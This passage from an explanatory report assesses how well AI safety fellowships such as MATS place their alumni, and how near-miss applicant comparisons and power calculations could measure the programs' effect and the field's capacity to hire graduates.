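Publication counts also miss people who went into policy, started an organization or took a job that doesn't involve writing papers. For those who do publish, MATS could compare cohorts fairly by counting papers a fixed time after each program ended. If it counted them after 12 months, it would have the first results for a cohort of 120 in late summer 2027.

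### Where alumni work

MATS's figure of about 80% of alumni working in AI safety or security covers all its cohorts, so it would fall only slowly if newer cohorts did worse. If 80% of the first 348 fellows worked in the field but only 60% of the latest 98 did, the overall figure would still be 76%.

Surveys give more detail, but many alumni don't answer them. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% of respondents were doing alignment work, with 49% in jobs or internships and 29% doing independent research. The 72 respondents were 46% of the roughly 157 alumni of the first four programs, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were in the field, to 90%, if all of them were. It was probably well inside that range, but the 78% figure may be too high because people whose careers are going well are more likely to answer such a survey.

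The same survey asked about alumni's publications, and 78% of those who answered thought that, if they hadn't done MATS, theirs would "possibly" or "probably" not exist. Someone who saw only a one-in-five chance of that could truthfully have answered "possibly". About a quarter of respondents said MATS had sped up their publication by at least a month.

MATS's 2025 survey, with 123 respondents, breaks careers down by cohort, but the results are hard to use. The breakdown covers 106 people in groups of 4 to 20. It puts about 95% of them at AI safety organizations and 81% at frontier AI companies, so at least three quarters would have to be in both categories. Safety staff at a company such as Anthropic might count as both. But the accompanying text gives the share at safety organizations as 50% to 80% or more, which suggests an error.

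Nearly a third of the 106 took part in Summer 2025 and had barely finished when MATS ran the survey in the third quarter of that year. MATS gives no response rate, but 123 people would be 28% of the 446 it had trained by the end of the year. In its overview, MATS advises treating the results as an upper bound.

A dataset of 647 alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and ERA, also suggests that about 80% stay in AI safety. About 4.5% worked at frontier companies outside a dedicated safety team. The person who compiled the dataset relied on AI tools and quick judgments instead of a formal definition of safety work. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of research on hiring in the field, suggests that the true share who stay may be lower than 80%, especially for short or remote programs.

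The dataset is more informative about overlap between programs. About 21% of the alumni had done at least one other fellowship, and 13 had gone directly between SPAR and MATS. Both programs can count the same person as a success, so adding up their placements would overstate how many people entered the field. A second fellowship may still be worthwhile, since some people need six months of support instead of three.

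Kairos counted placements instead, and found about 80 people who had gone into full-time roles at core AI safety organizations after taking part in its programs, which include SPAR. An AI agent searched for past participants, and staff checked each person it found. Kairos considers the count conservative and believes its programs were the main reason for a large fraction of the placements. But it doesn't say how many participants it searched for, so the placement rate is unknown. It would be about 8% if there were 1,000 participants and 4% if there were 2,000.

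That doesn't make SPAR ten times worse than MATS. Kairos leaves out people doing independent research, whom MATS includes, and SPAR is only part-time.

### An audit of 17 programs

None of these sources tracks rejected applicants. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, found that none of the 17 programs in the audit discussed earlier had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and none had specified its measures of success before a cohort began. BlueDot reported that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months but didn't define the term.

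Thomas-Walters considered MATS one of the most transparent of the 17, but worried that it might be "measuring its selection function and reporting it as its treatment effect". In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters argued that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but people may also be willing to work unpaid because they see no other way to enter it.

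Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into safety careers faster, not to be the only reason they get there. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed, unpublished evaluations of MATS, and that its staff might judge impact better than independent evaluators who didn't know the field. Others responded that a grantmaker choosing between grants isn't necessarily measuring what would have happened without the grants, and that nobody else can check or learn from an unpublished evaluation. Kidd supported having an independent evaluator for AI safety but thought it would struggle to hire people with enough expertise.

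Speeding up careers is a real benefit, and Thomas-Walters pointed out that it is easy to measure. A program could compare how long fellows and similar rejected applicants take to get their first safety job. If fellows take 8 months on average and the rejected applicants take 20, fellows gain an average of one year of work in the field, even if everyone eventually gets a safety job.

One commenter suggested that MATS run a stronger test by choosing one cohort at random from its best applicants. Kidd objected that this would waste the time of mentors, who are volunteers and want to work only with the best people. Kidd added that "every MATS cohort counts" because AGI may be only a few years away, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear.

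How much randomizing weakens a cohort depends on how many places are filled by lottery. In the selection model used earlier, if a program admitted its top 63 applicants as usual and filled the other 63 places by lottery from the next 126, the average fellow would be only about 0.03 standard deviations weaker. The loss would be larger if a few fellows produce most of the impact, and some mentors would still get people they had ranked lower. But Kidd's objection doesn't apply to Thomas-Walters's own proposal, which uses past admissions decisions and doesn't change who gets in.

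### Comparing fellows with near-miss applicants

Thomas-Walters proposed a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above an admission cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should be very similar, because small differences in score are mostly noise. If their later careers differ sharply, the program is the most likely reason.

Suppose the share of applicants who later work in AI safety rises steadily from 30% at a score of 60 to 50% just below the cutoff of 80, then jumps to 65% just above it. The program's effect at the cutoff is 15 percentage points. Comparing all fellows with all rejected applicants would give a larger gap, but part of it would exist without the program because stronger applicants are more likely to work in AI safety anyway.

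The jump at the cutoff measures the effect on the marginal fellow, which is what a funder needs to know when deciding whether to pay for ten more places. It doesn't measure whether those ten people would take mentor time from the other fellows, or how much the program helps its strongest fellows.

The method works only if the score largely decides who gets in, and at MATS it doesn't, because streams rank the finalists themselves. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2023) deals with a similar problem in postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH staff reviewed applications again after scoring and didn't always follow the order of the scores, so the paper instead matches fellows to rejected applicants with similar scores and backgrounds.

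One study found that a fellowship raised the chance of later winning a major independent research grant by 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points, or one additional independent researcher for every 22 to 38 fellowships. MATS could use the same approach, or compare the last person each stream admitted with the next person on its list.

The choice of outcome matters too. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a 2026 analysis of UK grants, finds that winners later raised more research income but overall did no better on other academic measures, although women who won improved their citations compared with women who didn't. Similarly, a MATS place might help someone get a job without making them a better researcher.

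A study also has to follow people who leave the field. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compares scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant with those who narrowly won one. Among those who stayed active, a near miss raised the probability of publishing a highly cited paper in the next ten years by 6.1%. Rejection may have motivated them, but it may also have driven out weaker scientists, which would make the remaining ones look better. The same selection effect could bias a fellowship study that compared only people still in AI safety.

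#### The few fellows who matter most

The commenter who stressed the impact of ML4Good's top three participants objected that comparing the fifteenth and sixteenth applicants gives no information about those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, so the program may make more difference to those near the cutoff.

A program could add more value through either its star fellows or its marginal ones. Suppose a star would contribute 100 units of value by entering the field, and the program raises the chance of that from 90% to 95%. Suppose also that a marginal fellow would contribute 10 units, and the program raises their chance of entering from 30% to 60%. The program then adds 5 units through the star and 3 through the marginal fellow, even though it changes the marginal fellow's chances much more.

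The stars who matter to a decision about growth are those the selectors would otherwise miss, and their effect would be hard to measure in a study of near-misses. If one marginal applicant in 100 were a star, a group of 63 such applicants would have a 53% chance of containing none.

### How large an effect a study could detect

MATS's 126 offers and 63 waitlisted applicants in Summer 2026 give an idea of what one cohort could reveal. If about half of each group would be working in AI safety at follow-up without any effect from the program, then

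smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/126 + 1/63)) ≈ 0.22

The 2.8 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level. The study could therefore detect a difference of about 22 percentage points with one cohort, or about 10 with five cohorts of the same size. Detecting a true effect of 6 points would take about 13 cohorts, or more than four years of admissions at three cohorts a year.

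This calculation compares everyone who got an offer with everyone on the waiting list, so the result would partly reflect the first group being stronger. A regression discontinuity design corrects for that, but according to *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations*, it typically needs three to four times the sample of a randomized trial. On that basis, the smallest detectable gap would be 37 to 43 points with one MATS cohort and 17 to 19 points with five.

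The required sample can be even larger. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* finds that four real studies would have needed 9 to 17 times as many schools or students. At that rate, a study of five MATS cohorts could detect an effect only if it were at least 29 to 40 points. Fellowships differ from schools, so the true requirement could be higher or lower, but a study of one cohort would be useful only if the program had a very large effect.

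Some people on the waiting list may also have got in later that summer, joined a later cohort or gone to another fellowship. If a fifth of them ended up with equivalent training, a true effect of 20 points would look like a gap of 16. MATS could correct for this by recording who took part and dividing the gap by the difference in participation, but this would make the estimate less precise.

A small study can easily mislead people who treat an unclear result as a failure. If one cohort showed a gap of 5 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about -10 to 20. The program might have no effect, or it might bring one more person into the field for every five fellows, which at $100,000 per fellow would cost $500,000 per additional person. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) recommends reporting the smallest effect a completed study could have detected, because power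 calculations based on the observed effect are often unreliable.

Thomas-Walters suggested pooling several fellowships to get a larger sample. Most of the career data are already on LinkedIn, and Kairos is building Talent Commons, a database where programs can share information about consenting participants and applicants. The programs would have to agree on what counts as safety work before looking at the results, and preferably have someone classify jobs without knowing who had been a fellow. They would also need a lawful basis, such as fresh consent, to reuse old applications. Pooling would give a more precise average, but that average could hide differences between programs, such as a large effect at MATS and none at a shorter program.

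### Whether the field can employ more graduates

Kairos and Constellation estimate that about 20 research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. The estimate partly extrapolates from data up to late 2024, so it may be too low given SPAR's recent growth. It also combines programs that range from a few hours a week to full-time research.

Estimates put the number of researchers already in the field at a few thousand. If there are 3,000 and the number grows by 25% a year, the rate Kidd has cited, there will be 750 new positions in the first year. That is one for every three fellows, using the middle of the estimated range for the number of fellows. Some fellows will start a PhD or do another fellowship before looking for a job, but many of the others will be competing with each other for these positions.

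Some MATS fellows struggled to find work even when there were fewer graduates. About five months after the 2024 extension, MATS followed up with 18 of its 36 fellows. Of these, 61% were working full time on AI safety and 22% were doing some related work, but three (17%) were unemployed. Almost everyone had hoped to join an existing safety organization, and MATS found nobody who had planned to join a frontier company and had done so. With so few respondents, the true unemployment rate could have been from about 4% to 41%, and the job market has changed since.

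Employers seem to need non-researchers more urgently than researchers. Kairos and Constellation report that research openings often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while openings for program managers, operations staff and similar roles often draw hundreds of applications but five or fewer qualified applicants. They counted about seven fellowships for non-researchers, which take around 300 fellows a year. Both organizations were launching a program for non-researchers at the time, so they had a reason to emphasize the shortage. A commenter thought that employers were asking for too much AI safety knowledge and that a good manager could learn enough in a few weeks.

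Even within research, the shortage is mainly of senior people. The organizations in MATS's 23 interviews said they had too few people to supervise juniors, so they hired only those who could work with little help. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches a similar conclusion and also finds that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, so space doesn't always limit their size.

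A larger cohort of junior researchers could ease this shortage once some are ready to supervise others, but it would help less if AI takes over much of the work in the meantime. The organizations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more people with good judgment about what to research.

Some interviewees said three months was often too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently, and wanted to observe candidates for longer. Others wanted four-week trials so they could assess four or five times as many people. A program that followed the first group's advice would spend more on longer extensions, while one that followed the second's would take more people and do less research. MATS didn't measure how many jobs went unfilled.

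Fellows can also create jobs. MATS alumni have started at least 30 organizations and teams. If each employs ten people, that is at least 300 jobs, or two for every three fellows MATS had trained by the end of 2025. Some of those organizations would have existed anyway, but Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS.

### One job and two candidates

When jobs are scarce, a fellow who gets one may take it from someone else. Suppose a safety organization has one opening and two candidates. Ana has just finished a fellowship and would do work worth 10 units a year. Ben hasn't done one and would do work worth 8. Without the fellowship, Ana would have stayed in another field and Ben would have got the job.

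The fellowship can report that it placed one researcher. But if Ben leaves AI safety, the field has one researcher either way, and the gain is only 2 units. If Ben instead takes another safety job that would have stayed empty and does work worth 6 there, the gain is 8. If there had been no Ben and the first job would otherwise have stayed empty, the gain is the full 10.

Adding fellows helps most when employers can't fill their openings. If dozens of qualified people apply for each research job, an additional fellow mostly raises the quality of the person hired, perhaps only slightly. Even then, the program may save employers time, since a place at MATS and a mentor's reference make a candidate easier to assess.

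Competition for jobs also complicates the comparison with near-miss applicants. If Ben had narrowly missed a place in Ana's program, a study would find that Ana got a safety job and Ben didn't. That would look like a large effect, even though the program only changed which of them was hired. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a similar effect in science funding. Applicants just above a grant cutoff went on to accumulate more than twice as much funding as those just below it, partly because those who missed the cutoff stopped competing.

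Employers know more about this than alumni do. Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers, when they hire a fellow, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the fellow hadn't applied. None of the 17 programs had published this kind of information. The closest example Thomas-Walters found was from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases in which it recommended someone an organization wasn't otherwise considering and the organization hired them.
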